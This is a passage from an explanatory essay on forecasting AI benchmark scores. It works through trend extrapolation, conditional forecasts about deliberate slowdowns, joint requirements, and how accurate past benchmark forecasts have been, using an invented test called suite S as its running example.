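The slope of a trend can also change. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the ECI rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Ho and colleagues found the same change, and showed that a straight-line forecast made in September 2024 would have been slightly too low for the following year.

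FrontierMath Tier 4 is a more dramatic case. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post that builds a toy model from Epoch AI's code, matches a score of 50% on Tier 4 to 161.6 ECI points and a score of 95% to 176, give or take 4. The best models of June and July 2026 had about 162 points on Epoch AI's list. At 14 points a year, the curve would have put 95% about a year away, but the 98% that OpenAI claims for GPT-6 Astra came that September. Corrections to the problems may explain part of the difference, and the post says to take its curves "with a huge grain of salt".

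Jumps like these bring the date forward but add little to the probability for suite S, because the forecast of 2.3 years is already well within the ten-year deadline. A slowdown could lower the probability substantially, and the most likely cause that Ho and colleagues mention is slower growth in training compute. They estimate that if compute stopped growing, better algorithms alone would add about 0.3 units of capability a year, a little over half the present pace. Suite S would then take just over four years. But their range for that figure is 0.1 to 0.5, and at 0.1 suite S would take about twelve years and miss the deadline.

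A slowdown matters much less if it begins later. After one more year at the 2026 speed, the score on suite S would be 62%, and 14% of that speed would be enough to reach the threshold in the remaining nine years. After two more years, the score would be 86%, and 3% of that speed would be enough in the remaining eight. A slowdown that begins in 2027 might therefore keep the score below the threshold, but one that begins in 2029 or later is very unlikely to.

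But it would be a mistake to redraw the curve after every surprising release. When Ho and colleagues ran their detector for sudden accelerations on artificial data that contained none, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time.

### Hard final items

The most serious objection concerns the top of the curve. Suppose that 320 of suite S's items are ordinary and the other 80 are of a kind that no present system can do. The scores of 10% and 30% then come entirely from the ordinary items. Systems could master all of those on schedule and stop at 80%. To reach 360 they would need half of the hard items as well, and the scores from 2025 and 2026 contain no information about when that will happen. (Wrong answer keys can hold a score down in the same way.)

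*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* questions what o3-mini's 32% score on the benchmark shows. Its author, a former International Mathematical Olympiad medallist, found the model worse at competition proofs than he had been in ninth grade, and he suspected that many FrontierMath problems had turned out to be unexpectedly simple for a machine. If so, a later rise from 30% to 60% could mean either that models were solving more of these simple problems or that their ability had really changed, and outsiders who can't see the problems couldn't tell which. The difficulty labels didn't help much, since by OpenAI's figures o3-mini solved 28% of the supposedly hardest tier, only slightly less than its overall score.

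There are two reasons not to make too much of this. First, Ho and colleagues think their method tends to overestimate the difficulty of new tests, because almost all the scores on them are still low and lie on the flat part of the curve. Second, the delay may be short if the final items are hard only because they are long. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) links an item's difficulty for models to the time people need for it, and Ho and colleagues found a similar link between capability and the length of tasks that models can complete, most of them in software. Ho and colleagues' figures show that length growing by a factor of about 7.6 a year. At that rate, if the last items on suite S take an expert a hundred times as long as the ordinary ones, systems would reach them only about 2.3 years later. This estimate doesn't apply if the items are hard for another reason, such as needing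 a kind of vision that the models lack.

If the last items to be solved are especially hard, the early part of the forecast doesn't change, but the final gains in score become less likely. Data from the lower half of the curve can't show how much less likely. The best evidence would come from finding out what the items that every system fails have in common, and for a private test, only the people who hold it can do that.

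### From the curve to a probability

A curve fitted to past scores gives a date. To get a probability, the forecaster has to estimate how likely different rates of progress are, then add up the probabilities of those fast enough to meet the deadline.

Pimpale and colleagues did this by resampling. They drew 10,000 random variations of their data, fitted the curve to each, and recorded when it reached the target. For SWE-bench Verified with the best available harnesses, the central date for reaching 90% was March 2026, and the 95% interval ran from October 2025 to September 2027. For RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, the central date for matching human experts was December 2026, but the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. Both intervals extend further after the central date than before it, as one should expect when time equals distance divided by speed. On suite S, doubling the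 speed shortens the wait by 1.1 years, and halving it adds 2.3.

Resampling covers only the scatter in the data, and with two scores there is nothing to resample. The alternative is to choose a distribution for the average speed over the coming decade by judgement, and to say so openly. A simple choice is a log-normal distribution, which treats twice the central speed and half of it as equally likely. It needs a central speed and the factor by which that speed may typically be wrong (one standard deviation). Suite S reaches 90% in time if the average speed is at least 23% of the 2026 speed.

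The last column of the next table includes two further deductions. The first is for a 15% chance that the final items are of a different kind, in which case 50% replaces the curve's answer. The second is for a 1% chance each year that progress on such tests stops for good before a system reaches the target score. Both of these chances are guesses, and readers can substitute their own.

| Central speed | Typical error | Chance from speed alone | After both deductions |
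|---|---|---|---|
| Same as 2026 | a factor of 2 | 98% | 89% |
| Same as 2026 | a factor of 3 | 91% | 83% |
| Half of 2026 | a factor of 2 | 87% | 78% |
| Half of 2026 | a factor of 3 | 77% | 69% |

The third row seems the most sensible for a two-point trend, since it allows for the slowdown that usually follows an impressive year. Its estimate is close to the 80% to 90% from the record of earlier tests. Both estimates rest mostly on the same few years of fast progress, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they were independent. If those years were exceptional, both estimates are too high.

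Anna's 90% for suite S is close to the first row, so she is in effect betting that 2026 was a normal year. Ben's 60% is below all four rows. To get there, even with the last row's assumptions, he would have to think there is about a 50% chance that the final items are of a different kind. Anna and Ben can argue about these two assumptions, which is more useful than arguing about whether AI progress is fast or slow.

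## How do conditions and joint requirements change the probability?

Anna and Ben may agree about the technology and still disagree about whether governments and AI companies will deliberately slow it down. The trend calculation used a single range of speeds to cover every cause of slow progress. Treating deliberate slowdowns separately can help, because a forecaster may know a lot about machine learning and very little about politics.

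A conditional forecast is a probability for an event on the assumption that some other stated event occurs. For the invented suite S, suppose Anna thinks that a system has a 95% chance of reaching 360 items by the end of 2036 if there is no coordinated slowdown, and an 80% chance if there is one. To get a single probability she also needs the chance of a slowdown. If she puts the chance of avoiding one at 75%, the law of total probability gives

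P(pass) = P(pass | no slowdown) × P(no slowdown) + P(pass | slowdown) × P(slowdown)
= 0.95 × 0.75 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.9125,

or about 91%. (The vertical bar means "given".) All of these inputs are illustrations.

The answer is a weighted average, so it has to lie between 80% and 95%. If Anna thought there was a 50% chance of a slowdown, she would get 87.5%. If she kept her original estimate of that chance but thought a slowdown would leave only a 40% chance of a pass, the total would fall to 81%.

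The 78% from the trend calculation already allows for slow progress from any cause, so Anna would be counting the same danger twice if she reduced it again for politics. The record of earlier tests comes from years without a coordinated slowdown, so a forecast based on it is closer to one that assumes no such slowdown.

### How much of a slowdown?

In September 2026 the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). It is unclear whether they will act together. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition, profit motives and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles.

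One company, Anthropic, did delay training. Its head, Dario Amodei, revealed the delay in an essay, which *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported at the end of November. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly for reasons of security and alignment (getting a model to behave as intended). A six-week delay hardly matters for suite S, because at the 2026 speed a system would pass years before the deadline.

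A much longer pause is conceivable. In *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an opinion piece in Mint, members of a research group propose halting production of the chips that can train new models. They think such a pause could last a decade or more.

Anna's 80% therefore covers very different events, and she would do better to separate them. Say she gives a 20% chance to a mild slowdown, after which a pass is 90% likely, and a 5% chance to a long halt, after which a pass is 40% likely. The total probability of a pass is 0.7125 + 0.18 + 0.02, which is about 91% again. The law works for any number of cases, as long as exactly one of them must happen.

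### Bets that are off if the condition fails

Anna could also bet on her 95% directly, by agreeing with Ben that nobody pays if there is a slowdown. The idea goes back to Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician who treated probabilities as personal degrees of belief. Baratgin (2021), in *Discovering Early de Finetti's Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals*, found it in a typescript from September 1928. In de Finetti's example, someone bets that a coin will show heads if he throws it, and then doesn't throw it. He hasn't won, even though standard formal logic counts an "if" statement as true whenever its first part is false. De Finetti concluded that such a bet needs a third result besides won and lost. In lectures of 1932–33 he gave the example of a football bet that is void if the teams draw.

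The probability of an "if" statement can depend heavily on how it is read. On the logician's reading, "if there is a slowdown, a system will still pass suite S" is false only if a slowdown happens and no system passes. Anna gives a slowdown a 25% chance and, if one happens, a 20% chance that no system passes, so the statement has a 0.25 × 0.20 = 5% chance of being false and a 95% chance of being true. People usually mean the probability that a system passes given a slowdown, which is 80%. A bet that is void without a slowdown measures this probability.

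To see why, suppose that Anna risks $900 to win $100 that a system will pass, with the bet off if there is a slowdown. Her expected gain is

0.75 × (0.95 × $100 − 0.05 × $900) = $37.50.

The chance of no slowdown, 0.75, multiplies everything inside the brackets. It scales the gain but can't turn it into a loss, so the break-even point depends only on the probability of a pass given no slowdown. Without the condition, the same bet would be worth $12.50 to her, because in the slowdown cases she would be risking $900 on an 80% chance of a pass.

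De Finetti also showed that the price of a called-off bet must be consistent with a person's other probabilities. Suppose Carl gives a 75% chance of no slowdown and a 95% chance of a pass if there is no slowdown, but only a 65% chance of both. Each deal in the table is fair according to one of these probabilities.

| Carl's deal | No slowdown, pass | No slowdown, no pass | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
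| Sells for $65 a ticket that pays $100 if there is no slowdown and a system passes | −$35 | +$65 | +$65 |
| Buys for $71.25 a ticket that pays $95 if there is no slowdown | +$23.75 | +$23.75 | −$71.25 |
| Buys for $95 a ticket that pays $100 if a system passes, with a refund if there is a slowdown | +$5 | −$95 | $0 |
| **Total** | **−$6.25** | **−$6.25** | **−$6.25** |

Carl loses $6.25 whatever happens. To avoid a guaranteed loss, his probability for both events together must be 0.95 × 0.75 = 71.25%. If it were higher, an opponent could reverse the deals and he would lose again. In general, the conditional probability must equal the probability of both events divided by the probability of the condition.

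A called-off bet does not reflect what the bettors think about the condition itself. Ben could put the overall chance of a pass at 60% and still agree with Anna that it is 95% without a slowdown, if he thinks a slowdown is 75% likely and would leave about a 48% chance of a pass. He and Anna would then have nothing to bet on once they excluded slowdowns, although they are 30 points apart on the original question.

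### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal claim

A conditional probability describes what to expect after learning that a condition holds, which is different from what to expect if somebody makes it hold. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* makes this argument about markets that trade in conditional bets. The drop in Anna's figures from 95% to 80% therefore doesn't show that a slowdown would cut the chance of a pass by 15 points. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, Dynomight jokes that a market would rate readers of the Dynomight blog as more charming and good-looking than other people, although reading it has no such effect.

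With AI, the likely complication is that alarming progress makes a slowdown more probable. Suppose the technology has an even chance of allowing a fast decade or a slow one, with these made-up figures for suite S:

| Underlying pace | Chance of a slowdown | Pass without a slowdown | Pass with a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 40% | 98% | 85% |
| Slow | 10% | 93% | 60% |

The overall chance of a slowdown is 25%. Four-fifths of slowdowns come in fast decades, so the chance of a pass given a slowdown is 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 60% = 80%. Without a slowdown, it is 0.4 × 98% + 0.6 × 93% = 95%. These match Anna's numbers. A government that imposed a slowdown without regard to the pace would lower the chance of a pass by 13 points in a fast decade and 33 in a slow one, an average of 23. The 15-point gap between 80% and 95% understates this effect because slowdowns tend to come when systems are likely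 to pass anyway.

With different figures, a pass could even be more likely given a slowdown than without one, although the slowdown itself delayed progress. This does not affect the 91%, which requires only the probability of each combination, but it matters to anyone using the forecast to decide whether a slowdown is a good idea.

### Conditions in published forecasts

Readers can easily miss a forecast's condition when the forecast is quoted as a single date. The AI Futures Project, which regularly forecasts AI milestones, states in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) that its dates assume progress "as fast as is technically feasible". Its earlier documentation implied that the dates allowed for non-technical delays, but some of its forecasters had explicitly excluded them.

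Brendan Halstead gives a 60% chance that an "Automated Coder" will exist by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. An Automated Coder is an AI that the leading company would keep using for coding even if that meant firing its human software engineers. To get a forecast that allows for deliberate delay, a reader has to estimate how likely a delay is and how much it would lower the 80%. For example, if there is a 25% chance of a delay that would cut the 80% to 40%, the overall probability is 70%.

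The project uses this condition because it finds the technical question more informative than guesses about various levels of slowdown. That is sensible for studying the technology, but the condition is very strict. If it is read literally, Anthropic's six-week delay may already have broken it, in which case a conditional bet on the same terms would be void.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a different kind of condition. The institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

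A headline that experts expect AGI by 2050 drops the 80%. Multiplying it back in gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the even-odds date moves to the late 2050s. For superforecasters, who also gave 80% but a median date of 2047, the chance by 2047 is again about 40%. (These products are approximate, since the median answers to two questions needn't come from the same person.)

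### An average or every subject

The institute's definition of AGI also contains a demanding joint requirement. The system must beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system that met this standard in law but not in accounting would not qualify.

Averaging above 80% on a test is likewise much easier than scoring above 80% in every subject. Barnett and Besiroglu's bet, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, used the stricter requirement for MMLU.

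Suppose the 400 invented items of suite S fall into ten subjects of 40. A system that gets 37 right in each of nine subjects and 27 in the tenth has 360 right in all, or 90%, so it passes on the average. If the rule required 90% in each subject, the system would fail, because 27 out of 40 is 67.5%.

Luck makes the stricter rule harder to meet even for a system with no weak subject. If a system has a 92.5% chance of getting each item right, independently of the others, it gets at least 360 right overall in about 97% of runs. It gets at least 36 right in a given subject 82% of the time, but in all ten subjects only 14% of the time. To have a 90% chance of clearing every subject, it would need a nearly 97% chance of getting each item right. A forecaster who misunderstands which rule "90% on suite S" refers to could be off by years.

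### Eight tasks out of ten

Some predictions require a certain number of separate tasks. A bet between the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, sets the bar at eight out of ten. Suppose that each of ten tasks has an 80% chance of falling to AI by the deadline. If they are independent, the chance of at least eight successes is

45 × 0.8⁸ × 0.2² + 10 × 0.8⁹ × 0.2 + 0.8¹⁰ = 0.68.

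The three terms are the chances of exactly eight, nine and ten successes, and 45 is the number of ways to choose the two tasks that fail. If the tasks are independent, the chance of success on each must be about 89% to give a 91% chance of at least eight successes.

At the other extreme, the tasks might be perfectly correlated, so that AI does all ten or none. The chance of at least eight is then 80%. The true correlation is probably somewhere between the two extremes, but the chance of at least eight may not fall between the two results. The third column in the next table assumes an even chance of a good decade, when each task is 95% likely, and a poor one, when each is 65% likely. The average is still 80% per task.

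| Tasks required | Independent | Good or poor decade | Perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 6 of 10 | 97% | 88% | 80% |
| At least 8 of 10 | 68% | 63% | 80% |
| At least 9 of 10 | 38% | 50% | 80% |
| All 10 | 11% | 31% | 80% |

Correlation between tasks makes very high and very low totals more common. This raises the chance of success when the prediction requires passing nearly every task and lowers it when the prediction allows many failures. When the prediction requires eight out of ten, the moderate correlation in the third column slightly lowers the chance, although perfect correlation raises it.

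Correlation between events can greatly change the probability of meeting a low bar. Barnett and Besiroglu bet that no more than one of seven events would happen, so they would lose if two or more did. If each of seven events had a 30% chance, the chance of at least two would be 67% if they were independent but only 30% if they were perfectly correlated.

AI successes on different tasks are likely to be correlated. The same model often attempts many of the tasks, and Krakauer found that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. A new training method or more computing power can improve many skills at once, and a coordinated slowdown would delay most of them. The correlation should be weaker for a list that mixes mathematics problems with physical tasks such as a robot washing dishes, because better written reasoning doesn't improve a robot's dexterity.

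A practical way to handle this is to choose two or three scenarios, estimate the chance of each task within each scenario, and then average the totals with the law of total probability. The third column of the table uses this method. It still assumes that tasks are independent within each scenario, but this is a much better approximation than assuming independence throughout.

### One system or several

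"AI can do all ten tasks" might mean that a single system can do them all, or that each task can be done by some system. The first version can never be more likely than the second, since a single system that does every task satisfies both. It also requires somebody to test that system on every task. The Metaculus question on weakly general AI uses the single-system version.

The same distinction applies to the items within a single benchmark. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses a test on which forecasters had overestimated the score. It reports that 87% of the test's problems had been solved by at least one model at some point, but no single model achieved that score.

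On the invented suite S, two systems might each get 300 items right, well short of the 360 needed to pass. If their errors were independent, both would be right on about 225 items and only one on about 150, so at least one would be right on about 375. A developer could put both inside one harness and enter the result as a single system, but the harness would have to choose between their answers. To reach 360, it would have to pick the correct answer on 135 of the 150 items that only one system got right. In practice, the errors would overlap more, since systems tend to fail on the same hard items.

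## How accurate have forecasts of benchmark scores been?

The probabilities given so far for the invented suite S depend on a guess about how fast systems will improve, so the accuracy of past guesses matters. Since 2021 several groups have collected forecasts of benchmark scores and later compared them with the results, though none of these exercises has run for ten years. Most of the early forecasts were far too low. By 2025 the errors were smaller, with some forecasts too high and others too low.

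### A contest on four tests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group had created the MATH test, paid for a contest on Hypermind, a site where people win money for accurate forecasts. Between 60 and 70 people forecast the best score any AI system would have reached on each of four tests by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two were MATH and MMLU. The third tested whether systems could recognise what was happening in short videos, and the fourth measured how often they still labelled a picture correctly after someone had altered it to fool them.

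| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score in June 2022 | Error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points too low |
| Video | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 points too low |
| Altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 points too high |

For each test, the forecasters also gave a range that they thought was 90% likely to contain the result. Two of the four results, MATH and MMLU, fell outside it. If the 90% figure had been accurate and the results independent, the chance of two or more misses would have been about 5%.

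The MATH error was so large partly because of when Google announced its Minerva model. The record had been about 7% until Minerva's score of 50.3% came out on the day the question closed. If Google had waited one more day, the forecast of 12.7% would have been about six points too high. But the forecasters would still have underestimated how quickly MATH scores would rise. They expected systems to take almost four years to reach 52%, in June 2025, and Minerva came close to that score in less than a year.

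The forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the prizes came to about $80 per person for each test. The site also limited how wide a range they could enter. But Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, to forecast the best MATH score in 2026. Samotsvety could enter any range it liked and still gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% by then.

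Some forecasters did better in the second year. In July 2022, after seeing Minerva's result, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The best MATH score was 69.6%, close to the middle of his range, and the best MMLU score was 86.4%, somewhat above the middle. Metaculus users did slightly better than he did. The Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH, but their central forecast for MMLU in July 2022 was much too low at 72.5%. Steinhardt had calculated that combining two already published methods would give about 74%.

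Two good forecasts could easily be luck, and Steinhardt assessed their accuracy himself. But he had written down his reasons, so others can check whether he was right by accident. For MATH, he had listed several possible sources of improvement, and most of them contributed roughly as much as he expected. He had forgotten that the next models would be trained on more data as well as being larger.

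### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was a much bigger exercise. From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people, some of them superforecasters and some experts in particular fields, forecast threats to humanity and try to change one another's minds. A few of the questions were about AI tests. By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions, and it gives the results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

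| Outcome | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

QuALITY consists of multiple-choice questions about long passages of text. The result of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, also settled some bets.

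The probability assigned to an outcome is the chance forecasters gave beforehand to what then happened. For the olympiad, the superforecasters' 2.3% corresponds to odds of about 42 to 1 against, and the experts' 8.6% to almost 11 to 1 against. For a benchmark score, the probability has to cover a range, because nobody gives much probability to a result of exactly 87.3%. The natural range is every score at least as high as the one that systems reached. Suppose a forecaster gives the invented suite S a 50% chance of a best score of at least 60% at the end of 2027, and a 10% chance of at least 80%. If the best score is 80%, the forecaster assigned 10% to the outcome.

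One such low figure doesn't show that a forecaster is poorly calibrated, since even a well-calibrated forecaster should see a result in the top tenth of their range one time in ten. Over many questions, though, a well-calibrated forecaster's figures should spread evenly from 0 to 100% and average 50%. If the four outcomes were independent, such a forecaster would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of an average as low as the superforecasters' 9.7%, and about a 4% chance of one as low as the experts' 24.6%.

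Scores on different tests tend to rise together. If the four outcomes had been perfectly correlated, the superforecasters' average would be no more surprising than a single result in the top tenth of their range, and the experts' no more surprising than one in the top quarter. The truth is somewhere between perfect correlation and independence, so there is fairly good evidence that the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but only weak evidence that the experts did.

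Although the experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. On green technology, the experts did worse in both of the examples that the institute gives. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the real cost was $7.50. They also expected nearly twice as much carbon dioxide to be captured from the air as the superforecasters did, and both forecasts were more than thirty times the true amount. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their smaller errors on AI are not enough to show that they knew more or that superforecasters can be ignored. Some of their lead on MATH may also come from having heard about Minerva before they answered. Minerva had already scored 50% on MATH when the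 superforecasters, in the first round, gave only a 5% chance of a score above 55% in 2024.

The typical participant failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the 38 questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such formulas, but "no change" would have been a terrible forecast for MATH. The median of all the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was still no evidence that it beat the trend formula. This is a reason to start from the extended trend when forecasting scores on suite S, and to make people justify any departure from it.

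### The survey for 2025

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 on AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress. Its 421 respondents forecast the best scores on five tests at the end of 2025. Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Test | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Result | Actual speed divided by forecast speed |
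|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | not a percentage |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.7 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.9 |

OSWorld consists of everyday computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document, and Cybench consists of problems from professional hacking competitions. On RE-Bench, a system scores 0 if it leaves the starting code unchanged and 1 if it matches an expert's reference solution.

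The last column, which is not from Epoch AI, is the actual rise in score divided by the rise that respondents expected, with scores converted to log-odds as in the calculations for suite S. The same ratio for MATH in the 2021 contest is 3.9, meaning that systems improved about four times as fast as forecasters expected. In 2025 the largest error was a factor of two, and on SWE-bench Verified systems improved more slowly than expected.

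The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, because it combined two groups whose errors happened to cancel. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, reporting a score of about 24% on a test where the previous best was 2%. The median forecast made before the announcement was around 30 points below the eventual result, and the median made afterwards was around 10 points above it. The second group's smaller error offset the first group's because the second group was larger. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 of the 413 people on the leaderboard had answered before o3 and 275 after. If OpenAI had announced o3 in February, the survey would have badly underestimated AI again.

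The starting scores in the table are also less reliable than they look. Binksmith and colleagues told respondents that the best result on Cybench was 35%, but a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model. That accounts for part of the 20-point miss. Some respondents also argued that AI companies would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test because they would attract unwelcome attention, but the companies did report them. On FrontierMath, the 24% was OpenAI's own figure, while the result at the end of the year came from Epoch AI, whose best score for o3 was only 18.7%. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July.

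Respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, though their reasons sound sensible. Many AI companies were working specifically on that test, and some respondents noted that scores usually climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. The best score rose by 26 points but fell short of their forecasts. Faulty test items may partly explain the shortfall. Anyone who extends a logistic curve for suite S is relying on much the same reasoning as these respondents.

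#### Were the ranges wide enough?

Respondents could add a range that they thought was 80% likely to contain the result. Across the five tests, 557 of the 684 usable ranges (81%) contained it, which is very close to the 80% expected from well-calibrated forecasts. The share varied from 87% on SWE-bench Verified to 70% on Cybench. But there were only five results, so a single surprise could have made hundreds of ranges miss. Fewer than two in five of the people who answered each question gave a usable range, and they were probably the more careful ones.

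The respondents were typical only of people who follow AI closely. Most had come through X or the site's newsletter. About three-quarters claimed some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Those who thought so scored slightly worse on the benchmark questions than the others, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The group was less accurate about revenue than about benchmarks. Its median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of three AI companies was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion.

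Some better-known forecasts for 2025 overestimated progress instead. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies AI forecasting, came third in the survey even though she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of that year. The best actual score was 74.5%. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the project's own staff estimate that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace across all the quantities they had predicted.

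### Are forecasts for 2026 too low again?

The first results for 2026 make it doubtful that forecasters have caught up, at least for experts in general, though it would have been reasonable to think so after 2025.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere who make forecasts every month. Superforecasters and members of the public answer many of the same questions. The November and December 2025 wave included a question about the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier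 than the median expert had expected.

The set had only 15 problems, so the experts' 14% amounts to about two problems and GPT-5.2's 33% to five. One reader of the institute's post pointed out that four earlier models had each solved just one problem, but together they had solved three different ones. A model with a 20% chance of solving each problem would get five or more right in about 16% of attempts. Since the forecast was for the best score from any model, one lucky run could determine the result. The experts' forecast was almost certainly too low, but it is hard to tell by how much from a difference of three problems.

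The next example depends on more items. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, estimates the length of software task that a model has an 80% chance of completing, measured by the time a human expert would need. In April 2026 the record was an hour and a half. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the record at the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, so more than four-fifths of the rise that the experts expected by December had already happened.

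On this measure the superforecasters, who had been the pessimists, expected the fastest progress. They thought models would reach eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the experts thought 2030 and the public 2037.

People who work on AI forecasting full time had similar trouble. In January 2026 Cotra forecast that by December models would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. The record was then just under five hours. By early March she wrote, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), that her software forecasts already felt much too conservative. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" means software engineering) describes another researcher's surprise at the models of late 2025 and then again at those of early 2026. The AI Futures Project, which had moved its forecasts to later dates during 2025, moved them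 earlier again. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Progress did not outpace every forecast. Cotra had also forecast that the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise from 154 to 169 during 2026, and by the summer the best models were at about 162, almost exactly halfway. She had given about an 80% chance that by the end of the year an AI would play Pokémon, or a video game of similar difficulty, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. In June Anthropic's Fable model finished one of the Pokémon games in about 50 hours, and *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) compares this with the time a child would need.

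A forecast of the best score by the end of the year can be proven too low in May, because the best score so far can only go up, but it can't be proven too high until the year is over. Judging forecasts midyear therefore makes underestimation look more common than it will in the final count. This also happened with the 2025 survey. In December 2024, o3 had already beaten the FrontierMath score that early respondents expected for the whole of 2025, but a year later the forecasts' overall record was mixed.

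#### Has the bias shrunk?

Forecasts by people who follow AI closely have probably become more accurate. In 2022, forecasts were too low by 38 points on MATH and 10 points on MMLU. On the four tests in the 2025 survey that use percentages, the median forecasts were too low by about 7 points on average, though one was too high.

However, both the forecasters and the tests changed between the two sets of forecasts. Hypermind's contestants were general forecasters, whereas the 2025 respondents were enthusiasts who had chosen to take an AI survey, so the improvement may reflect who answered rather than anything people had learned. The expert panel of 2025 and 2026, which the institute picked, still seems to have forecast too low. The largest error, on MATH, came from one sudden jump, as did the early respondents' error on FrontierMath. Forecasts tend to look accurate between jumps. People may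 be no better at predicting jumps than before, and the 2025 jump may just have come while the survey was still open, when later respondents could take it into account.

I would therefore not raise a forecast for suite S just because older forecasts were too low. In early 2025, raising the survey's median forecasts would have made the one for SWE-bench Verified less accurate and the one for Cybench more accurate. There is a case for raising a forecast from a general expert panel, but much less of one if the forecast already extends recent scores.

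### From one year to ten

The longest-range benchmark forecast in this record that anyone can check came from Hypermind contestants, who predicted a MATH score of 52% for June 2025. Systems had passed 90% nine months before that date, at least on the usual subset of problems. This is only one forecast, and the same people had missed the 2022 result for the same reason.

There is little evidence from other fields on how accurate long-range forecasts are. In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy looked at old forecasts of ten years or more, but found it hard to judge their accuracy because most were too vague to score or had no probabilities. Philip Tetlock, whose research produced the idea of superforecasters, later worked with colleagues on judgements made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would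 acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which national borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster with time for borders. In most years neither borders nor the list of nuclear powers changes. Benchmark scores change far more often, so we can learn little from these studies about how fast accuracy fades for AI forecasts.

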